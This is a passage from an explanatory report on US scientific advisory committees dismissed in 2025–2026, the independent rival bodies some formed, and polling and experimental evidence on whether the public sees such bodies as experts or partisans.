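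The Nature Record therefore kept a common scope, a single team and most of the official review procedure. Federal agencies have not cleared it, and none has to receive it. Its authors had two advantages over the climate authors. They had nearly finished a draft when the government cancelled the work, whereas the climate authors had almost three years to go. They also had no official version to compete with, because an executive order had created the project and another could end it. The climate authors knew that the law still required a sixth assessment and that the government might produce its own.

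### Answering the Energy Department

In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, commissioned a report on climate science from the Climate Working Group, five researchers who doubt that global warming is as serious as most of their colleagues believe. Its members were Judith Curry, John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Dozens of scientists replied with a joint rebuttal of about 450 pages. They and other critics accused the group of using data selectively and leaving out research that contradicted it, and some scientists the group had cited said it had distorted their findings.

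A rebuttal is easier to organise than an assessment, because the document being rebutted sets the scope and each expert can address the passages closest to their field. It is also less useful to someone designing a sewer, who needs to know what conditions to expect rather than what another report got wrong. The National Academies published a separate review of the evidence in the same year. Its 16-member committee concluded that the case for treating greenhouse gases as a danger was now "reinforced by even stronger evidence", according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*.

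Eos, AGU's news magazine, reported that despite both replies, the administration used the working group's report to justify withdrawing the endangerment finding. That finding was the government's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and require regulation.

A lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had more effect on the report's standing. They accused the department of breaking FACA's rules on balance and openness. Emails released in the case show Koonin urging the others to keep messages off government addresses, where the public could request them, according to *A peek behind the curtain* (2026) on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists who strongly oppose Koonin's group. The judge ruled against the department on 30 January 2026. The ruling concerned procedure, so readers still need the rebuttal to learn what is wrong with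 the report's science.

### The government's restart

The administration took the five published assessments offline in summer 2025. Wright told CNN that officials were reviewing them and would "come out with updated reports", according to GPS Daily's *US to rewrite its past national climate reports*. Climate.us, an independent website, posted a copy of the fifth assessment.

In December Curry told Waldman that the government had contacted the Climate Working Group about writing the sixth assessment, and that she expected all five members to take part. McKitrick said nobody had contacted him yet, and the White House did not comment. Eos later reported as fact that the group was working on the assessment. Ryan Maue, a former chief scientist at NOAA, had also announced that he was working on a new climate report as a "volunteer effort", using the AI systems Gemini and Grok.

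In early July 2026 news emerged that the government had revived the USGCRP under Matthew Wielicki, a former geochemist at the University of Alabama who has called climate change an "imaginary problem". A White House spokesperson said the programme had for too long served "political agendas instead of sound science". The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *Trump Admin Hands Control of U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2026) that Wielicki was "utterly unqualified" and urged Congress to protect the assessment's independence.

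The working group's drafts, which UCS has put online, give the criticism in more detail. In *Critique of the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, the group objected to an "advocacy tone", too much attention to extreme scenarios, and the promotion of wind and solar power without properly accounting for the costs. It also argued that the confidence scale was inflated. That complaint is reasonable, since few readers would guess that "high confidence" could rest on moderate evidence and medium consensus.

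The group's main example is weaker. It criticised the fifth assessment for stating with very high confidence that human emissions had caused all the warming of the industrial era, and contrasted this with the more careful wording of the UN's climate panel. But the group also quotes the panel's best estimate, which is that people had caused 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, while natural causes had changed the temperature by at most a few tenths of a degree in either direction. The assessment's wording was blunter, but its substance was much the same.

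Another Climate Working Group draft, *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, called for a complete replacement of that assessment.

Some of the assessment's supporters also want it to change, but in the opposite direction from the working group, which thought the fifth assessment had strayed too far into policy. Joe Árvai, who studies how people make decisions about climate risk and helped review the fourth assessment, complains in *The National Climate Assessment is broken* that the assessments offer too little help in choosing between policies. He compares them to a doctor who diagnoses a serious illness and then sends the patient away without discussing treatment. He would add thousands of case studies of what places have tried and how it went, much as Moss's committee proposed in 2019. He expects Wielicki's appointment to make matters worse.

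### The proposal to amend the fifth assessment

On 25 August 2026 the government proposed a narrower change than the working group had wanted. The government would add a warning that the highest-emission scenarios in the fifth assessment are implausible, and tell federal agencies not to treat them as likely or "policy-relevant". Frazin (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* that UN scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible.

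Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and an organiser of the U.S. Climate Collection, asked the government to withdraw the whole amendment. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, Kopp (2026) accepted that the highest scenario is unlikely. In that scenario, greenhouse gases and other influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. He cited projections with a median of 5.1 watts and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. But the fifth assessment had already labelled the scenario "Very High" and used several lower ones.

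Kopp mainly objects that an unlikely outcome can still matter for policy. Engineers, for example, design flood defences for rare floods. The extreme scenario also helps researchers study a world 4°C warmer, because more climate models reach that level under it. Kopp cites a forecast, based on current trends in policy and technology, of 2.0–3.9°C of warming by 2100. Warming of 4°C is therefore near the edge of what might happen, even if the scenario's emissions path is not.

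*Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) also points out that the government proposed a warning about the assessment's highest scenario but not its lowest, which is even less likely by Kopp's figures. If the aim were only to flag implausible futures, both would need a warning. The administration's advisers had faulted the fifth assessment for inadequate review, but the government did not identify who had prepared and reviewed its own amendment, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*.

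The public comment period closed on 9 September 2026. Wielicki is now responsible for the sixth assessment, which is due in 2027 under the 1990 Act's four-year limit, although the original timetable had put it in 2028. The deadline has little force in practice, since nine years passed between the first assessment and the second.

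## Other dismissed US committees that carried on, and the many that did not

The cancelled climate assessment made national news, but the second Trump administration closed many smaller advisory committees with far less publicity. *Attacks on Independent Science and How We're Fighting Back* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it terminated 194 federal advisory committees in 2025, 151 of them in scientific agencies, compared with 23 terminations in 2024. Six more closed in the first half of 2026. Gretchen Goldman, who helped organise the 2019 particle panel, is now president of UCS. Her staff compiled the figures because the government's public database listed no terminations after 2024.

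### Checking the count

UCS campaigns against the closures, but its total is compatible with a second count, by the journal Nature. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, Scientific American's republication of the Nature analysis, reports more than 100 terminations at science agencies. The health department closed 77 committees, the National Science Foundation (NSF) 14 of its 52, NASA 6 of its 11 and the Energy Department 6, which makes 103. UCS's total also covers other agencies, such as the EPA. Both counts also show that 2025 was exceptional. The health department had closed only two committees in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than ten in only one year since 1997.

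UCS also published a much lower figure in *UCS Is Building an Alliance for Independent Science* (Reed, 2025), which says the administration disbanded 51 of 188 science committees in its first six months. That count used a narrower definition, since many committees in scientific agencies do not deal mainly with science.

The administration said it was closing committees to shrink the bureaucracy. An executive order of February 2025 aimed to "minimize Government waste and abuse", and a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Nature that a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" had done little to inform policy during the pandemic. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), agreed that committees can outlive their purpose and that agencies should review them regularly. But she thought closing so many at once deprived the government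 of advice and public scrutiny.

The number of committees terminated is an imperfect measure of lost advice. The Energy Department merged the work of its six committees into one, which first met in March 2026, so some of that advice continues in a less specialised form. Other committees still exist but seldom meet. The health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

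### A manual for dismissed advisers

The UCS toolkit of May 2025 was meant for scientists on these committees. Christopher Frey, who had chaired the 2019 panel, was one of its three authors. The toolkit presents FACA's rules on charters, balance and open meetings as a model for independent groups. It also covers disclosure and records. On official science committees, members declare conflicts of interest, people with financial conflicts do not serve, and the public can read the written comments and see who spoke.

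In its toolkit, the Union of Concerned Scientists envisages three situations in which scientists might form their own committee. A disbanded committee may regroup, a new group may work alongside an official committee whose members the government has replaced, or scientists may take up a subject that no official committee covers. The Union does not assume that every lost committee needs a successor, and advises founders to ask first whether the old charter could work without the agency and whether there would be a clear benefit, such as having advice ready for a future government.

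By November 2025 UCS was calling its network of such groups an "alliance for independent science". Reed, who had also attended the 2019 meeting, found advisers better prepared than in Trump's first term. Many had expected to lose their posts, and some were keeping in touch on the messaging app Signal.

### The census committee

The Commerce Department closed the Census Scientific Advisory Committee in March 2025. Its chair, Barbara Entwisle, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, began planning with other members to continue soon afterwards. The Independent Census Scientific Advisory Committee held its first meeting online on 18 September. It took up the agenda of the cancelled spring meeting, as Government Executive's *Census advisory committee meets despite Trump administration nixing it* (2025) reported:

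- how to keep people's answers confidential in the 2030 census;
- how to set a "privacy loss budget", a limit on what published figures can reveal about individuals, for data shared with the tax agency;
- a new dataset on who is exposed to environmental hazards.

Members did most of the work beforehand and approved 26 recommendations unanimously in three hours, whereas the official committee's meetings used to last a day and a half.

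The National Conference on Citizenship (NCOC), a civic organisation, hosts the committee and provides administrative support. Census Bureau staff used to give presentations to the old committee, but none attended this time, according to NCOC's *Census Advisory Committee Continues Work with Support from NCOC*. Members relied on the bureau's published documents. The committee follows much of the UCS advice on openness. Savell (2025) announced in *Fall 2025 I‑CSAC Meeting* that the recommendations, slides and a recording were online, and invited the public to suggest topics.

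When Government Executive asked for comment, the bureau said only that the public could comment on its surveys through the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and encouraged people to do so. In effect, it gave the committee, whose members it had once chosen and vetted, the same standing as any other member of the public.

The committee's second meeting, on 26 March 2026, shows how hard it is for outsiders to get the timing right. Members voted unanimously to restore the original design of the 2026 Census Test, a rehearsal for the 2030 count. Three days earlier, the bureau had confirmed that it would cut the test from six sites to two and try using postal workers to collect answers, according to The Census Project's *March 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). An earlier vote might not have helped, since hundreds of people and groups had already objected to the cuts. The Government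 Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that the Commerce Department had still not explained the changes to it by May.

Entwisle does not claim to know whether the bureau will listen. In her opening remarks at the first meeting, she argued that the bureau had never accepted advice merely because it came from an official committee, and had much more likely accepted it because it was useful. If she is right, losing official status should matter less than losing contact with staff. The committee made another 20 recommendations in autumn 2026, according to the National Conference on Citizenship.

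### Two groups for the EPA's work

In July 2026 UCS and the Environmental Protection Network (EPN), a group of former EPA staff, announced that they were convening former advisers on clean air and children's health. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) explained that the official clean air committee, CASAC, had new members, while the Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee had none.

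**Clean air.** The EPA named a new CASAC in March 2026, more than a year after dismissing the old one. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) objected that the new committee had the same chair as in Trump's first term, and that its members included a steel industry official and a member of a group that argues for more carbon dioxide in the air. Many volunteers in the rival Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group served on CASAC or its specialist panels, according to UCS's *Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group*, which also says the group plans to review the EPA's science assessments and monitor how the agency sets limits. UCS says the EPA vetted these former advisers for conflicts of interest, but the EPA's vetting cannot cover interests they have acquired since.

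Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026) was an early product of this collaboration, written for CASAC's meeting on 22 July. It asked for specialist panels to help with the current reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide, and cited an April 2019 letter in which CASAC itself had said it lacked the necessary expertise. Tony Cox, the committee's chair then and now, had signed that letter, which makes the argument difficult for him to dismiss, but neither he nor the EPA had to answer it.

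**Children's health.** EPA's official committee last met in August 2025, and its members' terms ran out the following February. In its *Call for Nominations*, EPA had said it expected to fill the vacancies by March 2026. In July the posts were still empty, and Jean-Marie Kauth, a committee member, said the committee was "just fading into nothing" (Borst 2026, *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes*). The delay is odd because the administration's own health strategy gives the committee the job of advancing research on childhood disease.

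Former members and other experts wrote to the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, on 30 September, urging him to appoint a balanced committee (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee*, 2026). They pointed out that the old committee had sent the agency recommendations more than 100 times. UCS lists the letter among its alliance's activities but mentions no reply. The group plans to stand in for the official committee while it is inactive and to monitor the EPA once the committee returns.

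Both groups are too new to judge by their results. So far they have mostly asked the EPA to restore or strengthen official advice, while the 2019 panel reviewed a draft policy document and proposed numerical limits.

### Why Climate.us is a different kind of project

The alliance also includes Climate.us, which former leaders of the government website Climate.gov set up after that site shut down. Climate.us gives the public information on subjects such as sea level rise, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Independent Science Initiative* (2025).

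Climate.us is a rescued public service, not an advisory body. Its staff explain climate science to the public, while the members of an advisory committee deliberate and agree on advice for decision-makers. This difference makes it easier for Climate.us to work outside government. A teacher can use one of its charts without any official's permission, but a recommendation on the census is useful only if the Census Bureau acts on it. A rescued service still needs money and data, but it doesn't need a formal role in government decisions.

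### Why some bodies gain a rival

Two important bodies have no rival on the UCS list. One is the National Science Board, which oversees and advises the NSF. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all the board's members. Nature counted 22 and UCS 25, possibly because a full board has 25 seats. A White House spokesperson cited a 2021 Supreme Court case that, in the administration's view, raised constitutional questions about members whom the Senate had not confirmed.

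The other is the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose grades determine which screening tests and other preventive services most insurers must cover for free. It did not meet to consider recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026. Meanwhile, Kennedy removed its chair and vice chair and named eight new members to the panel, which normally has 16, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026).

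Three things might explain why a body gains a rival: people outside the agency can use the rival's advice, an organisation is willing to host the rival, and the work needs no confidential data. The table compares seven bodies. Its entries on users and data are rough judgements.

| Official body | Users outside the agency | Host of a rival | Possible with public data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP (vaccines) | Doctors, states, insurers | CIDRAP | Mostly |
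| CASAC (clean air) | States, perhaps courts | UCS and EPN | Yes |
| Children's health committee | Doctors and states, on some subjects | UCS and EPN | Yes |
| Census committee | Very few | National Conference on Citizenship | Mostly |
| Preventive Services Task Force | Doctors, insurers | None listed | Yes |
| National Science Board | Congress, to some extent | None listed | Only the advice, not the oversight |
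| NASA astrophysics committee | Very few | None listed | Partly |

The presence of outside users does not explain well which committees gained rivals. The census committee regrouped within six months even though only the bureau can change the census, while the Task Force has a large audience but gained no rival. A ready audience probably affects a rival's influence more than its chance of forming.

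Public data seem to make a rival committee possible, but not likely. Most of the health department's committees assess confidential applications for research grants, so outsiders could not do that work. Nor could they easily replace the NIH boards that review the work of government laboratories. But the Task Force relies on reviews of research that outsiders could in principle repeat, if someone paid for them.

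Having a host organisation best matches which committees carried on, since every rival in the table has one. Personal connections helped too. Allison Plyer, a former chair of the official census committee, co-chairs the census project at the National Conference on Citizenship, and UCS had already worked with Frey and other air pollution experts in 2019. But the evidence is partly circular, because hosts also publicise their groups, and a few scientists who met without one might never have been listed. It is also not known how many disbanded committees looked for a host and failed to find one.

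Sometimes there is less need for a rival. Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told Nature that the agency still gets advice from the National Academies, whose surveys set out astronomers' priorities. The Task Force never closed, and its existing members could hope to meet again. When it met in November 2026, AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) said members had asked the right questions, but it also raised concerns about staffing and about edits made outside the meeting. The National Science Board is harder to replace, because an independent group could publish research priorities but could not oversee an agency that spends nearly $9 billion a year.

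### The committees nobody hears about

The UCS list is the best available guide to how often dismissed advisers regroup. It has six entries under independent advice, but only the census group is a terminated committee whose former members still meet to give advice. Two entries concern clean air and children's health, where the official committees still exist, at least on paper. In a fourth, former advisers on environmental justice are making videos about their past work. The other two are the Vaccine Integrity Project and a National Academies study.

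One committee out of 194 is about 0.5%. The list is incomplete, and Nature reported that scientists were also setting up a rival to the federal autism committee, whose members Kennedy had replaced. But even if UCS missed nine other revived committees, the rate would be only about 5%. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the 194 had finished their work or duplicated another committee, so their members had no reason to continue.

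Judging rival bodies by the famous ones therefore overstates how often they form. It probably also overstates how often they succeed, because people remember the million dollars the Climate Council raised and the 8–10 µg/m³ the particle panel recommended, while a group that met once and gave up leaves few records. The well-known cases can show how a rival body gains influence or loses credibility, but not how likely a newly dismissed committee is to form one or succeed. To estimate that, a researcher would have to start from the full list of terminated committees and ask the former members of each whether they tried to continue, what they produced and who used it.

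## Whether the public sees rival bodies as experts or as partisans

Experts who continue their work outside government might gain public trust because a minister can no longer dismiss them for an unwelcome answer. But opposing the government might also make them look partisan, so that its supporters stop listening however good the work is.

Some people may see a rival body as experts while others see it as partisan. If the body gains trust among a government's critics and loses as much among the government's supporters, its average rating stays the same, and only figures split by party will show the change. The most detailed figures come from recent American surveys about vaccines.

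### Medical societies against the CDC

From 21 to 24 November 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,006 American adults. It asked whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the American Medical Association (AMA) and the CDC disagreed about the safety of a vaccine. The table leaves out the 27% of all respondents who were not sure.

| Would accept the advice of | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
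|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 35% | 43% | 31% | 31% |
| CDC | 16% | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| Neither | 21% | 8% | 23% | 32% |

In every party, more people would accept the AMA's recommendation than the CDC's. This included Republicans, even under a Republican president, which counts against the idea that a government's supporters automatically side with its agencies. But Republicans were as likely to reject both bodies as to follow the AMA. Ken Winneg, who runs the center's surveys, said that most people in each party would accept the AMA's recommendation over the CDC's, but this is true only of those who picked one of the two. The AMA led by 50% to 13% among people aged 65 and over, while adults under 30 were about evenly divided.

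The CDC had just changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. That change probably had little effect on the answers, because half the respondents did not know what the website said and only 20% correctly picked the new statement.

The gap was wider for the American Academy of Pediatrics. On 3–17 February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,650 adults about a disagreement between the academy and the CDC over giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. The academy was chosen by 42% and the CDC by 11%, while 16% chose neither and 32% were unsure. The AMA led the CDC by 34% to 15%, almost the same margin as in November. On the causes of climate change, people preferred the National Academy of Sciences to the EPA by 30% to 14%, though 36% were unsure. The center's summary does not split these answers by party.

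An Axios/Ipsos poll of 1,225 adults in early March had a similar result, with 35% more confident in the academy's vaccine guidelines and 8% more confident in the CDC's. Axios (2026) reported that everyone else trusted the two equally, but CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026) lists 23% with equal confidence in both and 16% with confidence in neither.

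Colette Delawalla, who heads the campaign group Stand Up for Science, welcomed the February findings but said Annenberg's sample leaned towards wealthier, college-educated independents, according to Scientific American's *Americans trust federal scientists more than RFK, Jr., poll suggests*. The center weights its results and has followed the same panel since 2021, which makes its trends more reliable than any single figure. Andrew Nixon, the health department's spokesman, replied that trust in public health had begun to fall before the current administration. He is right about the period since the pandemic, but in Annenberg's series confidence in the CDC held steady through 2024 and then fell, from 76% in February 2024 to 67% in February 2025 and 60% in February 2026.

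### How much party matters

KFF asked a different question, about each source separately. In its poll of 1,334 adults on 23–29 September 2025, KFF (2025) found these shares with at least a fair amount of trust in a source for reliable information about vaccines:

| Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Their own doctor | 95% | 75% |
| American Academy of Pediatrics (parents only) | 89% | 54% |
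| AMA | 83% | 47% |
| CDC | 64% | 39% |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | 13% | 67% |

Republicans trusted the AMA somewhat more than the CDC, as in Annenberg's survey, but trusted Kennedy far more than either. If a pollster described the same disagreement as one between the AMA and Kennedy, Republicans might well choose Kennedy. This matters because rival bodies often disagree with a named minister rather than with an agency's staff. Annenberg's February survey found a similar difference in the public as a whole, with 67% confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies but only 43% in the agencies' leaders.

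The gap between the parties was also wider for the AMA (36 points) than for the CDC (25 points). The poll has no earlier figure for the AMA, so it is unclear whether opposing Kennedy made the AMA look partisan or the gap already existed.

People were more divided about acting on outside advice than about trusting it. KFF asked whether states should recommend vaccines that federal health agencies do not. Overall, 48% were in favour and 51% against, but support was 64% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. Some Republicans therefore trust the medical societies but still do not want their state to depart from federal advice.

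Polls conflict on whether Democrats or Republicans have more trust in the CDC itself. In January 2026, KFF (2026) found that 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted it for vaccine information. A poll by Harvard researchers and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations had fallen from 92% to 34% among Democrats in a year and risen from 63% to 67% among Republicans (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026). That poll sampled 2,205 adults (de Beaumont Foundation, 2026), so chance cannot explain such a large difference.

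The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the KFF and Harvard results. KFF asked about vaccines, whereas Harvard asked about recommendations to improve health, which include the administration's popular advice on diet. A Republican could approve of that advice and still distrust what the CDC publishes about vaccines. The same people may therefore trust a rival body over an official one on some subjects but not on others.

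### Old societies and new bodies

All these comparisons concern organisations that Americans have known for generations, and none includes the Vaccine Integrity Project, the Climate Council or Independent SAGE. The AMA dates from 1847, and people may extend to it some of the trust they have in their own doctor. Naming a new body in a poll would not settle how the public sees it, since many respondents would not have heard of it and would have to judge it by its name. Even with the AMA, about a third of the people in the February survey could not say whether they would follow it or the CDC.

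The surveys show that open conflict with a government need not ruin a body's reputation. In February 2026, 77% of Americans were still confident that the American Academy of Pediatrics provided trustworthy health information, even though it was suing the health department. But a group that began with the conflict has no goodwill from earlier work to offset what it loses, as a long-established society does.

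### Experiments on advocating a policy

Surveys cannot show whether taking a stand changes how people see an expert, because those who trust the expert may have already agreed with the stand. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by showing different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups.

In summer 2014, for a study published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, as a co-author recounts in The Conversation. The mildest version reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million, and the strongest called for specific policies, such as limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations. Eos reported that the choice of version hardly affected the credibility of Wilson or of scientists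 in general. Wilson's credibility fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

Some of the same researchers then varied the topic. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 American adults messages about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In the messages, a scientist offered information alone, an uncontroversial solution or a controversial one. The team later found errors in its data and published new figures (Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*). Compared with information alone, a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility score by 0.38 for flu, raised it by 0.26 for severe weather and lowered it by only 0.01 for climate change. Credibility depended largely on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

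*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment from January 2025 in which 996 people read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. The professor was written either as a science arbiter, in Pielke's terms, who only explained the effects, or as an issue advocate, who also told readers to get rid of their tiles. Readers rated the advocate as more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. The researchers had expected no difference. The advocate did not make more readers feel called to act.

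The Dutch result is weak support for a rival body that wants to campaign. Garden tiles are not a very contentious subject, and in his version the advocate also admitted uncertainty and mentioned that he had dug up his own tiles. Readers may have liked his candour and personal example rather than the advocacy.

### Experiments on party politics

The effects are much larger when scientists take sides between parties. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new page design.

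Nature's endorsement of Biden made Trump supporters trust the journal less. Their trust that it was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large.) Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of either candidate.

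Zhang also measured behaviour by letting participants ask for articles, from Nature and other sources, on how well vaccines worked against new Covid-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by about 0.15 standard deviations, so a body that endorses a candidate may slightly reduce trust in scientists who had no part in the decision.

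Individual scientists also lose credibility when they appear partisan. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political posts based on real ones. Compared with a neutral scientist, respondents rated a strongly Republican one 39% less credible and a strongly Democratic one 11% less credible. They rated a moderate Republican 9% less credible and a moderate Democrat 7% less credible. A second sample of 2,000 people produced similar results.

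On average, scientists did best by appearing neutral, but Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican ones lower, while Republicans generally preferred a moderately Republican scientist to a neutral one. Alabrese and colleagues also tested reactions to economists who posted politically charged research without any sign of their own politics. Republicans found these economists less credible when the research clashed with Republican views. A rival body on climate change could therefore lose part of its audience by publishing findings, even without recommending anything.

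### Experiments on vaccine messages

*Endorsements vs. information* reported in 2025 on an experiment run in October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available. An endorsement by President Trump cut Americans' intention to get vaccinated by 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised that intention by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people saw both, Fauci's endorsement cancelled out the drop caused by Trump's. Fauci had already disagreed with Trump in public by then, so a dispute with a president does not immediately stop an expert from persuading the president's supporters. But both men were endorsing the vaccine, so the experiment did not test what happens when they give opposite advice.

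In 2026 Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested the CDC's new text on autism. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, who read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less inclined to get them and trusted the CDC less, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The effect was similar regardless of people's politics.

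An official body can therefore lose trust through its own statements, even among the president's supporters, which may partly explain why the medical societies lead in the polls. But the new text still made people more afraid of vaccines, even though they trusted its publisher less. Böhm's team did not test whether a reply from outside experts would undo that added fear.

### Why the results differ

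Most of the difference comes from what the scientist advocates. Kotcher and van Sebille tested scientists' support for policies, while Zhang and Alabrese tested support for a party or candidate. Endorsing Biden shows a scientist's politics more clearly than giving an opinion about coal plants.

Reporting only an average can also understate the loss of trust in one group. Zhang's sample contained 2,349 Biden supporters and 1,536 Trump supporters. Weighting the endorsement's effects on the two groups by those numbers gives an average fall of about 0.27 standard deviations in trust that Nature was well informed, less than a third of the fall among Trump supporters.

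Surprise also affects trust. Trump supporters who thought Nature was not at all likely to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust only when people did not expect it from the speaker. By this reasoning, the Climate Council risked more trust by promising information and later campaigning than it would have by calling itself a campaign group from the start.

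When and where the experiments were run may also matter. Kotcher's team ran its experiment in 2014, before the pandemic made scientific advice a daily subject of political argument. Van Sebille's experiment took place in a country with many parties, where supporting a policy is a weaker sign of how someone votes.

Rival bodies' public statements fall somewhere between Dr Wilson's policy advocacy and Nature's political endorsement. The EPA's former particle panel recommended a numerical limit in a technical letter, which is close to policy advocacy. The Climate Council's election advertisements are closer to an endorsement. One of the Vaccine Integrity Project's commentaries criticised Kennedy, whom two thirds of Republicans trust on vaccines.

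No participants in these experiments were told that the experts had resigned or been dismissed from government, so the idea that leaving government raises trust is largely untested. Researchers could test it directly and cheaply by showing everyone the same vaccine review, telling some people that it came from ACIP, others that it came from a medical society and others that it came from dismissed ACIP members, and reporting the results by party.

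### When critics of mainstream science do the same

Anyone can set up a rival body. The Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), founded by the physicist Fred Singer in the 2000s, rejects the mainstream view that human emissions are causing dangerous warming. Its name imitates that of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and its long reports include a summary for policymakers, as the IPCC's do. The Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, publishes the NIPCC's reports. In Britain, doctors, scientists and others opposed to lockdowns formed the Health Advisory and Recovery Team (HART) in early 2021. Like Independent SAGE, it had professors among its members and published its own reading of the evidence on Covid-19.

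Opposition to a government is a poor test of expertise. Independent SAGE and HART both broke with ministers but gave opposite advice, so no one could consistently trust both. Rejecting all such groups would have meant rejecting the particle panel, although CASAC later agreed with it that the annual limit was too high. Official status is no better a test, since being commissioned by the energy secretary did not make the Climate Working Group's evidence any stronger.

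Public support cannot settle the question either, because critics of the mainstream have a large audience too. In Annenberg's November survey, 30% of adults and 48% of Republicans said the CDC's new statement on autism was closer to their own view than the old one. If a later government restored the old text, experts who objected could leave, found a rival body and expect many of those people to be receptive.

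### What an outsider can check

Some visible signs of expertise are easy to copy. Alabrese and colleagues found that seniority and a post at a highly ranked institution made a scientist more credible, but bodies on both sides of a dispute can usually find a few senior professors. Looking scientific may not help much. Van Sebille's team illustrated some copies of the article with a bar chart and others with a stock photograph, and found no significant difference in the professor's credibility.

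Readers learn more from a body's membership when they ask who chose the members and whether their expertise fits the question. The EPA had chosen the particle panel's members before the dispute began, so nobody could say they had picked one another for their opinions. Independent SAGE and HART both chose their own members. It also helps if people expected to disagree take part in the work itself.

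Sound method is the hardest sign of expertise to fake. A registered protocol and a published search, like those of the Vaccine Integrity Project's 2025 review, make it harder for a body to select only the evidence that supports its view. A long reference list doesn't do this, because a group can cite thousands of papers and still leave out the ones that contradict it. The test is fair to both sides, since a sceptical group could register a protocol too. But few members of the public will read a protocol, so the benefit depends on journalists, doctors and professional societies who do.

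**Disclosure** covers disagreements as well as interests. Independent SAGE refused to print Allyson Pollock's dissent, so its readers had less information than the particle panel's readers, who could see each member's written comments. Naming the funders lets readers look for a motive, although a motive does not make a finding wrong. In another report on the February survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 55% of respondents had at least some trust in vaccine scientists to be honest about who pays for their work.

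**Unwelcome findings and corrections** are also worth looking for. Annenberg's researchers have found that people judge scientists partly by whether they correct their mistakes and overcome their biases. If a body always finds what its supporters hope for, an outsider can't tell whether its findings come from good evidence or loyalty. The Vaccine Integrity Project reported extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after one RSV vaccine, and Independent SAGE supported the government's decision to delay second doses. Any similar examples in the work of the NIPCC or HART should count equally in those groups' favour.

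## Money, hosts and survival

Rival bodies have found several ways to pay for their staff and meetings. The table compares eight bodies, and a dash marks something unknown.

| Body | Founding money | Latest yearly income | Main donors | Host | Paid staff | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Science | £150,000 a year from one patron | £380,127 (2024–25) | Cannabis companies at first; now funders of work on psychedelics | Centre for Crime and Justice Studies at first | 3 | Active |
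| Climate Council | A$1.1 million from the public | A$9,005,959 (2024–25) | The public, foundations and wealthy families | None | 44 (2022–23) | Active |
| Particle panel | Host's support | – | – | UCS | None of its own | Closed |
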